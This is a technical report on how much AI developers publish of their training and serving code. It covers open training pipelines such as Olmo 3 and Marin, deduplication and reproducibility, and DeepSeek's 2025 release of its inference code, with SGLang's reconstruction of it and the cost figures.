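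The evidence since 2023 goes against the narrower claim that a public framework ties its users to its maker's hardware. The broader claim holds up better, because the companies that gained most from shared control of PyTorch were chip makers, most of them large, and a small lab still has to rent its chips.

### What the leading labs publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn money from access to their models, so publishing the code used to build them would help their competitors. Google and Meta have other large businesses and publish more infrastructure code, but they also hold back parts of their best work.

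| Developer | Published | Kept private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Triton and Gluon, the MRC specification, weights of the gpt-oss models and code to run them | Weights of its main GPT models, training framework, serving engine |
| Anthropic | A protocol for connecting models to other software, tools for testing and studying models | Weights of all Claude models, training framework, serving engine |
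| Google DeepMind and Google | JAX, MaxText, weights of the smaller Gemma models | Weights of Gemini, its training data and full recipe |
| Meta | Much of PyTorch, TorchTitan, communication software, weights of Llama models | Llama's training data and full recipe |
| xAI | Weights of older Grok models, code to run the first one | Weights of its current models, training framework |

Meta has gone furthest in publishing software from its own large training runs. In October 2025 it released torchcomms, a new communication layer for PyTorch, together with NCCLX, its extended version of Nvidia's NCCL library. Meta built NCCLX for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs and had used it to train Llama models. Few outsiders own clusters that large, so the code was most useful to other big companies and to chip makers who wanted PyTorch's communication layer to work well on their hardware.

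OpenAI's published tools leave out more, including how the company divides its main models among chips, schedules users' requests and recovers from failures during training. According to AMD, OpenAI's researchers use Triton to write kernels quickly, while its engineers use Gluon where speed matters most, as in serving. Outsiders can use both languages, and gpt-oss came with some kernels written in Triton.

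### Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

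Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some such secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. Finding them can take many expensive experiments, but a spy or a departing employee could memorise the result. The small kernel that Reflection replaced while training Beam is a modest public example. The same 10 per cent saving would be worth about $10 million on a $100 million run.

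Amodei's remark helps explain how a company can publish a large framework and still protect its lead. Many engineers already know the general methods for dividing a model among chips that Megatron Core and PyTorch contain. A lab can build on these frameworks and keep private the few changes or settings that make its models better. The amount of code a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how it reveals.

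Amodei's remark also combined the commercial and security arguments. He was warning about Chinese industrial espionage and wanted the American government to help protect the labs. If a training method were stolen, Anthropic could lose customers, and a foreign state could use the method to build a dangerous model. Both concerns favour keeping the method secret, so an outsider can't tell from secrecy alone which one matters more to a company.

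The motives are easier to tell apart where they conflict. MRC makes very large training runs more reliable for anyone who can afford them, including OpenAI's competitors and developers with weaker safeguards. OpenAI published it anyway, which suggests that the company valued compatible equipment more than keeping this improvement from others. Anthropic's model-testing tools, by contrast, can make other companies' models safer and do little to help those companies compete with Claude, so publishing them suits both motives.

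## Complete training pipelines released so that results can be checked, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 most people called a language model open if they could download its weights. With the weights, people can run a model but can't confirm what its developer says about its training, for example that a new filter improved the data or that the model never saw the questions in a later test. *OLMo* (2024) points out that Meta reported finding questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, in the training data of its Llama 2 model. Outsiders couldn't check this because the data stayed private. Since then several non-profit and university groups have published everything from training text to final weights. Others can now check many parts of the process at modest cost, though repeating a whole run can still take millions of dollars.

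*Crystal* (2024), from the open-training project LLM360, argues for releasing complete training pipelines. It says that because training is so expensive, much of what developers learn stays inside a few organisations, as does progress, and that a model whose data is all public is "fully auditable". *Olmo 3* adds a scientific argument. Researchers often test new training methods on open-weight models whose training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise a model's scores as much as correct ones, so a useless method may appear to work.

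The first OLMo release, in 2024, included tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step, because nobody can check trillions of tokens by reading them all.

### What each project released

EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-NeoX-20B, built the first widely used set of models for this kind of research. *Pythia* (2023) describes models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with code, data and saved states from throughout their training. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the last part of training from a saved state, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. The resulting models showed less gender bias, which the researchers could attribute to the pronouns because nothing else had changed. According to Ai2, other researchers have used Pythia to study how models memorise text and develop new abilities, but its largest model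 scores no better than chance on MMLU.

*LLM360* (2023) released two 7-billion-parameter models with their training and data-processing code, the order of the data, and the optimizer states (such as Adam's running averages). An outsider needs the optimizer states to resume training properly. The project later released a 65-billion-parameter model on the same terms, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) calls it the first fully open model of that size.

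Ai2's Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. OLMo-core is the main training program, and Open Instruct handles the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Separate programs filter the text, remove duplicates, search the training data for test questions and run the tests. Ai2 also published its training logs and a 150-billion-token sample of the data for people with less computing power. The full training sets are reconstructions of what the software sampled during the runs.

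Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its work while a model is still training. It uses Levanter, Stanford's public training framework. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the project logs the settings, code versions, data and results of every step, so that "anyone can retrace or reproduce the training". Reproducing the training, unlike retracing it, requires a great many of Google's TPUs.

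The Swiss model Apertus comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had since asked AI crawlers to stay away. Outsiders can test these claims only if they can see the data. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, lists the training data as released and documented. This listing confirms that the material is available, but not that the code works or that the filtering was complete.

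Apertus 1.5 was released in July 2026, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* lists its data, recipes, source code, logs and intermediate weights as open. The 70-billion-parameter version continued its predecessor's training with 2 trillion more tokens, according to Interconnects (2026). To check this step, someone could repeat it from the older weights with less than a seventh of the computation used for the original 15-trillion-token run.

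### How much code counts as open

The Open Source Initiative, which approves software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the complete code for training and running a system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. A developer who can't share some of the data may instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

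The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from the same year, has three classes. The lowest requires the weights, the architecture and documentation, but no training code. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The highest requires the whole pipeline, including the datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate weights.

A model can therefore meet the Open Source AI Definition even if missing text prevents outsiders from repeating its training. Marin avoids this by calling a model open source only if its weights, code and data are all public. Good tools don't make up for missing data. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor to the European index said that DeepSeek had published interesting technical work but that its models were too closed for serious auditing.

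Neither definition requires anyone to run the code and compare the result with the published model.

### From web pages to training data

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. It offers both the original pages and text already extracted from them, but the extracted text is full of menus and other clutter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained small models on this text and on text they extracted from the pages themselves, and their own extraction gave clearly better results. Ai2 also extracted text from the original pages for Olmo 3, using a different tool.

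Filters then remove spam, adult sites, pages in other languages, and pages that are too short, too long or too repetitive. Most of what is left is duplicates:

| Stage of Olmo 3's web data | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| After text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

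Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same number. Near-duplicates, such as an article that appears on two sites with different headers, call for a method like MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, applies a hash function to each sequence and keeps only the lowest number. Each distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the probability that both documents have the same lowest number equals the share of those sequences that appear in both.

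One match proves little, so Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions. They divided the resulting numbers into 14 bands of 8 and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one band. With r numbers in each of b bands, a given band matches with probability s^r, and no band matches with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

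If two documents are 75 per cent alike, each band matches the pair with a probability of 0.75⁸, or 0.10, and misses it with a probability of 0.90. All 14 bands miss the pair with a probability of 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, so the program finds about 77 per cent of such pairs. It finds 98.8 per cent of pairs that are 85 per cent alike, but only 5 per cent of those that are half alike.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier dataset that used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20. By the formula, these settings give almost the same result as FineWeb's for documents that are 75 per cent alike, but the cut-off is sharper. They would flag 30 per cent of pairs that are 70 per cent alike, compared with 56 per cent for FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues decided that this precision was not worth the extra computation.

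They also found that removing more duplicates did not always help. They first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the models. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that the program kept was worse than the text it removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the program had removed them from the old one. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models.

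For Olmo 3, Ai2 instead removed duplicates from the whole collection, sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, and repeated some of the best ones.

The last step is to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ai2 trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture of 3 billion tokens. It used the results to predict how any mixture would perform, then searched for the best one that repeated no source more than about four to seven times. By the 6ND rule, training each small model took 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one two-millionth of the roughly 10²⁴ used to train the 32-billion-parameter model. The final mixture contained 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, obtained by repeating text from a pool of 34 billion.

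### Why identical code can give different numbers

Whether a rerun succeeds depends on what it has to match. The strictest standard requires every bit of every weight to be the same. A looser one requires test scores that differ from the original's by no more than chance would explain. For many scientific purposes, it is enough that the rerun supports the same conclusion, such as that one data filter works better than another.

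Exact copies are difficult to produce because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums among many processors, and a kernel may split them differently for different batch sizes. A user's prompt can therefore give slightly different results depending on how many other requests the serving engine is handling. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

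In September 2025 the startup Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times, with random token selection turned off, and got 80 different answers. When it used batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the engine ran more slowly. Using another type of chip, or dividing the model among chips differently, can still change the order of addition.

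In training, a different batch size would change the updates even without rounding, because each one averages over a different set of examples.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Levanter* (2023), the same configuration always produces bit-for-bit identical results, even if a run stops and resumes. But Marin's 32-billion-parameter run changed configuration during training. It started on four blocks of TPUs and continued on three when spare capacity ran short. Marin then reduced the batch from 8,192 texts to 7,680, partly because 8,192 is not divisible by three. Later it moved the run to an older type of TPU and went back to 8,192. An exact copy would have to repeat all these changes on the same hardware.

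### Scores and conclusions

Matching scores are a more realistic aim. For the first OLMo release, Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on Nvidia's GPUs and once on AMD's, with slightly different batch sizes. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models performed almost equally well. This is good evidence that the recipe doesn't depend on one maker's chips, although Ai2 did both runs itself.

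Researchers can't judge whether two scores match without knowing how much scores vary by chance. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores. Ai2 tested the last 50 saved states of an older model to see how much its scores fluctuated. It then dropped some tests, including yes-or-no questions on which models kept switching between the two answers.

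Testing software can affect scores more than chance does. OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Ai2 model, scored 12.7 per cent on the MATH problems in Marin's tests but 31.0 per cent in Ai2's. Marin's own 32-billion-parameter model scored 15.3 and 36.8 per cent respectively. Comparing a score from one group with a score from the other would therefore be very misleading, though Marin's model scored higher than OLMo 2 32B in both groups' tests.

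### Errors in Marin's training run

Marin's public account of this run includes the team's mistakes. The model's prediction error, or loss, kept jumping, and after 80,000 steps the team could no longer control the jumps by limiting the size of updates. The team switched to a design that rescales the queries and keys in attention, and the jumps stopped.

In the final stage of training, the model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that it had trained on the test. A file of GSM8K test questions was in its copy of Dolmino, a collection of training data from Ai2. The file used a different answer format from Marin's test, so training on it made the expected format look unfamiliar and lowered the score. (The file's presence in the collection doesn't show that Ai2 trained on it.)

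Marin had already changed its code to skip this file, but the cluster still held a copy of the data made before the change. Someone who read only the corrected code would have concluded that the data was clean. An outsider needs the data the run used, or a log that identifies it, to find this kind of error.

The team found another fault in the way it shuffled the data. To avoid storing a long list of positions, its code calculated the new position of each block of text from the old one, x, as

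(a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of blocks and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a is 1, the blocks stay in their original order apart from the starting point. Other unlucky values can also give the model long stretches of similar text. Marin replaced the formula with a more thorough method and repeated the final stage with different mathematical data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 per cent. Because the team changed the shuffle and the data together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed, and separating them would take another trillion tokens of training.

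### What a full rerun would cost

Ai2 puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. The main pretraining stage, which covered 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 977,000 GPU-hours, or just under $2 million. Rerunning that stage without interruptions, at the speed Ai2 measured in steady running, would take about 780,000 GPU-hours and still cost around $1.6 million.

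For that money, an outsider would get a copy of a model that is already free to download. If anyone has repeated a run of this size in full, the repeat has attracted little notice. Developers with such budgets have more reason to build something new from the published parts. Marin, for example, copied the dimensions of OLMo 2 32B but trained its model on different data.

A successful rerun would show that the recipe as a whole works, but not which parts of it matter. To find that out, researchers use ablations, in which they train two models that differ in one respect and compare them.

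### What smaller experiments can check

Ablations are much cheaper than full reruns. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models for FineWeb, most on either 28 billion tokens or a few hundred billion. The whole set took about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $160,000 at Ai2's price of $2 per hour. The team published the models, the data and its processing code, datatrove, so other researchers can check a single comparison without repeating the rest. Ai2 reused the team's MinHash settings when it prepared scientific papers for Olmo 3.

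Ai2's Olmicro models, released in November 2026, are small enough to make complete training reruns affordable. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, while the largest takes a week on 16 such servers. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller models and predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that some results from small models carry over to larger ones.

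Results at one scale do not always hold at another. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token dataset in which every document appeared 100 times. A random sample of a billion tokens contained almost no duplicates, so an experiment on that sample would have missed the problem. Marin had trained a stable 8-billion-parameter model without rescaling queries and keys, and a trial run at 70 billion parameters was also stable, but the 32-billion-parameter run was not.

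Marin has since tried another kind of check, which costs outsiders almost nothing. In 2026 it published a forecast of the final loss of a 129-billion-parameter MoE model before training it. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a forecast of 2.252 and a lower actual loss. Marin could not have adjusted the forecast to fit the result, so the run fairly tested whether the team could predict how its recipe would perform at a larger scale.

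## DeepSeek publishes its production code, February to May 2025

At the start of 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1. Hosting companies struggled to serve them as cheaply as DeepSeek did, and some doubted its figures. On 1 March the Chinese company Luchen Technology announced that it would stop offering DeepSeek's models within a week. According to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025), insiders blamed high running costs, and Luchen's founder, You Yang, had publicly questioned DeepSeek's cost structure. DeepSeek had just spent a week publishing the main parts of its serving system. By 5 May the developers of SGLang had used them to build a public system that came close to DeepSeek's speed.

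### What outsiders could do with the weights

DeepSeek-V3 is an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. With the weights, outsiders could test, fine-tune and run it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that KTransformers, a public engine, ran the whole model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that cost about $10,000. That server handled one person at a time. DeepSeek's own customers got 20 to 22 tokens per second, with about 700 people sharing each eight-GPU server.

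Serving many people was harder. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, so a host needed at least two servers. It could split the model between them with tensor parallelism, which divides each layer into pieces. In tests that SGLang's developers ran later, each server in such a pair produced about 4,300 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $1.04 per million tokens, roughly what DeepSeek charged.

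The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described in detail the company's training framework, number formats and arrangement of serving GPUs, but anyone who wanted to use these methods still had to write the code themselves.

### Expert parallelism

Each of the model's 58 MoE layers has 256 experts, and the router picks 8 of them for each token, so an average expert gets one token in 32. (A separate shared expert processes every token.) If 100 people are using the model, an average expert gets about three tokens per step, but the GPU has to read all 44 million of the expert's parameters to process them. With 10,000 users, the expert would get about 310 tokens per step, and the GPU would read the same number of parameters.

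A pair of servers doesn't have enough memory for the KV caches of 10,000 users. Expert parallelism frees memory for them by spreading the experts over many more GPUs. Each GPU holds a few whole experts from every layer, and each token is sent to the GPUs that hold its experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that this avoids the exchange of partial results for each matrix that tensor parallelism requires.

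The routed experts take up about 41 GB per GPU when spread across 16 GPUs. DeepSeek used groups of 144 GPUs to generate answers, and each GPU held two routed experts per layer, or about 5 GB in total. The 36 GB this frees on each GPU can hold the caches of about 100 conversations of 5,000 tokens.

Attention needs a different arrangement. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one list of 512 numbers per token and layer, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position. At 2 bytes each, over 61 layers, the cache needs

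(512 + 64) × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096 bytes of cache per token. In DeepSeek's model, all the attention heads use the same compressed list, so GPUs that divided the heads among themselves would each need a copy of it. DeepSeek instead gives each GPU the complete attention weights and its own group of users, an arrangement called data parallelism.

### One token's route through a layer

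On 24 February 2025 DeepSeek began publishing code from this system, with a new release each day. Each token passes through three of the published programs in every MoE layer.

FlashMLA computes attention during decode, when the bottleneck is reading the cache. It handles users' texts of very different lengths and stores the cache in blocks of 64 tokens, much as PagedAttention does. On an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, it reads up to 3,000 GB per second. At that speed, reading the cache of a 5,000-token conversation takes about 0.12 milliseconds.

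After attention, the token is a list of 7,168 numbers on its home GPU. The router scores the 256 experts and picks the best eight. Suppose two of them are in the token's own server, three in a second server and three in a third. DeepEP, the communication library, then delivers the list to all eight, a step called dispatch. It sends the numbers in FP8, a one-byte format, so each copy is about 7 KB.

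The links between servers limit the speed of dispatch because they carry about 50 GB per second for each GPU, while the links inside a server carry about 160. When DeepSeek trains a model or reads prompts, DeepEP therefore sends one copy to each of the other servers, and the GPUs there pass it on. In the example, this reduces the data sent between servers from 43 KB to 14 KB. DeepSeek also designed the router to pick experts from at most four servers.

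Forwarding adds a delay, which matters more during decode, when a user is waiting for the next word. So DeepEP has separate decode kernels that send each copy directly to the GPU that needs it.

That GPU collects the tokens for each of its experts and uses DeepGEMM to multiply them by the expert's matrices. FP8 arithmetic is in theory twice as fast as 2-byte arithmetic, but the format covers a narrow range of values. Programs usually scale a whole matrix so that its largest number fits, and one unusually large number can then reduce many small ones to zero. DeepSeek uses a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's list and for every 128 × 128 block of weights.

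The H800 also loses precision when it adds up FP8 products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. It reduced the error by moving the partial sum to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. When DeepSeek trained two smaller models this way, their loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 2-byte arithmetic. The core of DeepGEMM is about 300 lines long, and DeepSeek reports that it outperforms kernels tuned by experts at most matrix sizes.

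DeepEP then returns the experts' outputs to the home GPU, a step called combine. Combine uses 2 bytes per number because it needs more precision. The token's new list is the sum of these outputs, weighted by the router's scores, plus the output of the shared expert. In decode, where each copy travels separately, one token generates 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 172 KB, of traffic in every MoE layer. Over 58 layers, that is about 10 MB for each token of the answer.

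### How two micro-batches hide the communication

During the training of DeepSeek-V3, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so GPUs that waited for it would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek splits each batch into two micro-batches and computes one while the other's tokens are travelling. If every stage takes equally long, the schedule looks like this:

| Time | GPU computes | Network carries |
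| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Attention for A | Combine for B, from the previous layer |
| 2 | Attention for B | Dispatch for A |
| 3 | Experts for A | Dispatch for B |
| 4 | Experts for B | Combine for A |

At time 5, micro-batch A starts the next layer while B's results return, and the cycle repeats. In practice the stages take different amounts of time, so for decode DeepSeek splits attention into two steps and uses a five-stage schedule.

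The method can reduce speed, because kernels are less efficient with smaller batches. SGLang's developers found that it raised prefill speed by 27 to 35 per cent. In decode, it raised speed by about 25 per cent with 256 tokens per GPU but lowered it by 27 per cent with 32.

Even perfect overlap can't make an answer arrive faster than the network allows. Zhao and colleagues work out the limit for GPUs that each process 32 tokens at a time. They count nine destinations per token, including the shared expert, and about 7,000 numbers per list:

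32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ÷ 50 GB per second = 121 microseconds

Communication for two micro-batches takes 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. DeepSeek's customers got about a third of that. In practice, attention to long texts often takes longer than the communication, and networks fall short of their rated speed.

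DualPipe applies the same idea to training. DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs. DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline, so that a GPU can compute the forward pass of one while the network carries data for the backward pass of another. It also shortens the idle time at the start and end of each batch. If F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass on one stage, W is the part of B spent on the weights' gradients, and C is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pass, the idle times for p stages are

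ordinary schedule: (p − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (p ÷ 2 − 1) × (C + B − 3W)

With 16 stages, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and C = 3, idle time falls from 45 units to 14, but each GPU stores the parameters of two stages instead of one. DeepSeek considered the extra memory use acceptable because the experts were spread across so many GPUs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work showing that the second copy of the parameters is unnecessary, because a version of DualPipe without the two-way feed also works.

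### Popular experts and stored caches

Some experts receive many more tokens than others. If the busiest GPU in a group gets twice the average number of tokens, the others spend half their time waiting for it. EPLB, the load balancer, counts how many tokens each expert has received, duplicates the busiest experts and rearranges all the experts among the GPUs. DeepSeek added 32 duplicates per layer, for a total of 288 experts, which divide evenly into nine per GPU on 32 GPUs or two per GPU on 144.

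In SGLang's tests, EPLB made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast, but the developers had planned the placement of experts using data that matched the test, whereas real traffic changes. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two more methods for reducing the remaining imbalance.

The last two components deal with storage. 3FS is a file system that spreads data across many servers' solid-state drives and uses fast network links so that storage doesn't slow down the GPUs. On 180 servers, it read 6.6 TiB (about 7.3 terabytes) per second. DeepSeek uses it for training data, saved states and old KV caches. Smallpond is a program for processing large datasets stored in 3FS.

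An old cache for 5,000 tokens takes up 350 MB, and 3FS can deliver it to one server in about 8 milliseconds. Recomputing it would take one of DeepSeek's prefill servers about 160 milliseconds.

### What DeepSeek kept back

The release did not include the training data or HAI-LLM, the framework DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. DualPipe, DeepEP and DeepGEMM are parts of a training system, so an outsider training a similar model would have had to connect them to another framework.

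DeepSeek didn't publish its complete serving engine either. It gave its reasons a few weeks later in a note, *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. The note says that the engine began as a copy of an early version of vLLM, but DeepSeek's engineers had since altered it heavily for their own models and tied it to the company's cluster-management tools. They also had no time to maintain a large public project, so they offered to contribute separate libraries and improvements to existing engines instead. The reasons are plausible, and it turned out that others could replace the missing engine fairly quickly.

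### Separate servers for prefill and decode

DeepSeek reads prompts (prefill) on one set of servers and generates answers (decode) on another. An engine that does both on the same servers has to interrupt answers in progress whenever a long prompt arrives, and users notice the pause. Separation also lets an operator choose a different number of GPUs for each job. In February 2025 DeepSeek's prefill groups had 4 servers and its decode groups had 18. The technical report, published two months earlier, had described decode groups of 40 servers with one expert per GPU, so a system built from the report would have differed from the one DeepSeek was running in February.

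Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had already separated the two phases in Mooncake, the serving system for its chatbot Kimi. SGLang's developers worked with the Mooncake team on their own version, which they describe in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). When a request arrives, SGLang pairs a prefill server with a decode server. The decode server reserves memory for the KV cache, and the prefill server processes the prompt and sends the cache. A transfer library, such as Mooncake's or Nvidia's NIXL, writes the data directly into the decode server's memory in the background. A 2,000-token prompt produces a 140 MB cache, which a 50 GB per second link can carry in about 3 milliseconds.

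DeepEP gave SGLang another reason to separate prefill from decode. It has different kernels for each phase, and SGLang could not use both kinds in the same group of GPUs with its method of dividing attention work by user. The prefill kernels calculate at run time how many tokens each GPU will receive. The decode kernels reserve a fixed amount of memory, which lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of kernels without waiting for the CPU to launch each one.

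### The 545 per cent margin

On the sixth day DeepSeek published an account of its serving system with figures from one day's traffic, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February. ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports that the company had never disclosed anything about its profits before. DeepSeek used 226.75 servers on average and assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

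226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × $2 × 24 hours = $87,072

The servers processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which were already in the cache on disk, and produced 168 billion output tokens. At DeepSeek-R1's prices, customers would have paid:

| Tokens | Billions | Price per million | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, in the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, not in the cache | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
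| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |

These rounded figures add up to $562,100; DeepSeek gives the total as $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545 per cent of the cost. Most companies state profit as a share of revenue, and by that measure the margin is 84.5 per cent.

DeepSeek cautioned that its real revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure. Many of the tokens came from DeepSeek-V3, which was cheaper than R1. The website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. But 15.5 per cent of the theoretical revenue would have covered the cost of its GPUs.

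DeepSeek's cost estimate is also low, because it leaves out salaries, research and training and counts only the servers in use. DeepSeek gave the others to its researchers at night. A company with no other use for its GPUs would have had to rent the peak number of servers, 278, around the clock, for $106,752 a day.

The technical figures are at least consistent with each other. A DeepSeek server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those speeds, the day's traffic would need about 95.5 servers for prefill and 131.4 for decode. The total of 226.9 is almost exactly the average number of servers DeepSeek reported.

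### SGLang's rebuild on 96 GPUs

SGLang's developers published their system on 5 May 2025, ten weeks after DeepSeek's first release. They ran it on 12 servers with eight H100s each, which Atlas Cloud had lent them. For prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server processed 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. Decode was 5.2 times as fast as with tensor parallelism, largely because each GPU could work on four times as many requests at once.

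LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. It gives no calculation, but the rent DeepSeek had assumed produces the same figure:

8 GPUs × $2 = $16 per hour

22,282 tokens per second × 3,600 = 80.2 million tokens per hour

$16 ÷ 80.2 = $0.20 per million tokens

LMSYS's estimate of $0.20 per million output tokens covers only the decode servers. Prefill, the step that reads prompts, costs about $0.085 per million input tokens at 52,300 tokens per second. DeepSeek's customers sent about 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token, and at that ratio prefill would add $0.13 per million output tokens. LMSYS compares its $0.20 with DeepSeek's price, which was about five times as high, but a price also has to pay for free users, idle hours and salaries. By the same calculation LMSYS used, DeepSeek's own decode servers cost $0.30 per million output tokens.

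SGLang thus appears to be faster than DeepSeek's own system, but the two sets of figures come from different conditions. DeepSeek had also published a recording of its system under test, called a profile, which is a closer match:

| System | Phase | Text length in tokens | Tokens per second per server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, real traffic | Prefill | Not given | 32,206 (without cached input) |
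| DeepSeek, profile | Prefill | 4,096 | 62,713 |
| SGLang | Prefill | 4,096 | 50,302 |
| SGLang, simulated perfect balance | Prefill | 4,096 | 59,337 |
| DeepSeek, real traffic | Decode | 4,989 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, profile | Decode | 4,096 | 18,598 |
| SGLang | Decode | 2,000 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, simulated token prediction | Decode | 4,000 | 17,373 |

Decode speed depends heavily on text length. DeepSeek's output tokens had an average of 4,989 tokens of cached text behind them, about two and a half times as many as in SGLang's fastest test. In that test, SGLang could therefore fit more requests on each GPU and had less cached text to read for each. In the closer comparison, at about 4,000 tokens, SGLang was 6.6 per cent behind DeepSeek.

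That result is partly simulated. DeepSeek-V3 can predict an extra token at each step, and Zhao and colleagues report that the prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes answers arrive 1.8 times as fast. SGLang could not yet fully combine this feature with its method of dividing attention, so its developers added dummy kernels to imitate the extra work and assumed that 70 per cent of the predictions would be right.

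The hardware differed too. The H100 computes as fast as the H800 in the number formats these models use, but its links between GPUs in a server are more than twice as fast. DeepSeek had the advantage of using twice as many servers per decode group, so each GPU had fewer experts to read.

Real traffic also rises and falls, while SGLang's tests kept the servers fully loaded. The developers had 12 servers and tested prefill on 4 and decode on 9, so they could not have run the two tests at the same time. In each test, they assumed that the other phase would never cause a delay.

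In SGLang's fastest test, each GPU worked on 256 requests at once, or 2,048 per server, and each request received about 11 tokens per second. DeepSeek's customers received about twice that, a difference users would have noticed. SGLang took 2 to 5 seconds to produce the first token. Comparing total output alone is misleading because an operator can nearly always raise a server's total by making each user wait longer.

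### How much of the know-how was in the code

Despite these differences, a public engine's decode speed had risen about fivefold, to within 7 per cent of DeepSeek's profile in a matched, partly simulated test. The technical report had already described expert parallelism, duplicated experts, separate prefill and decode servers and paired micro-batches in December. SGLang's developers report that, to their knowledge, they were the first to nearly match DeepSeek's throughput at this scale with open code, so the released code seems to have supplied something that the description did not.

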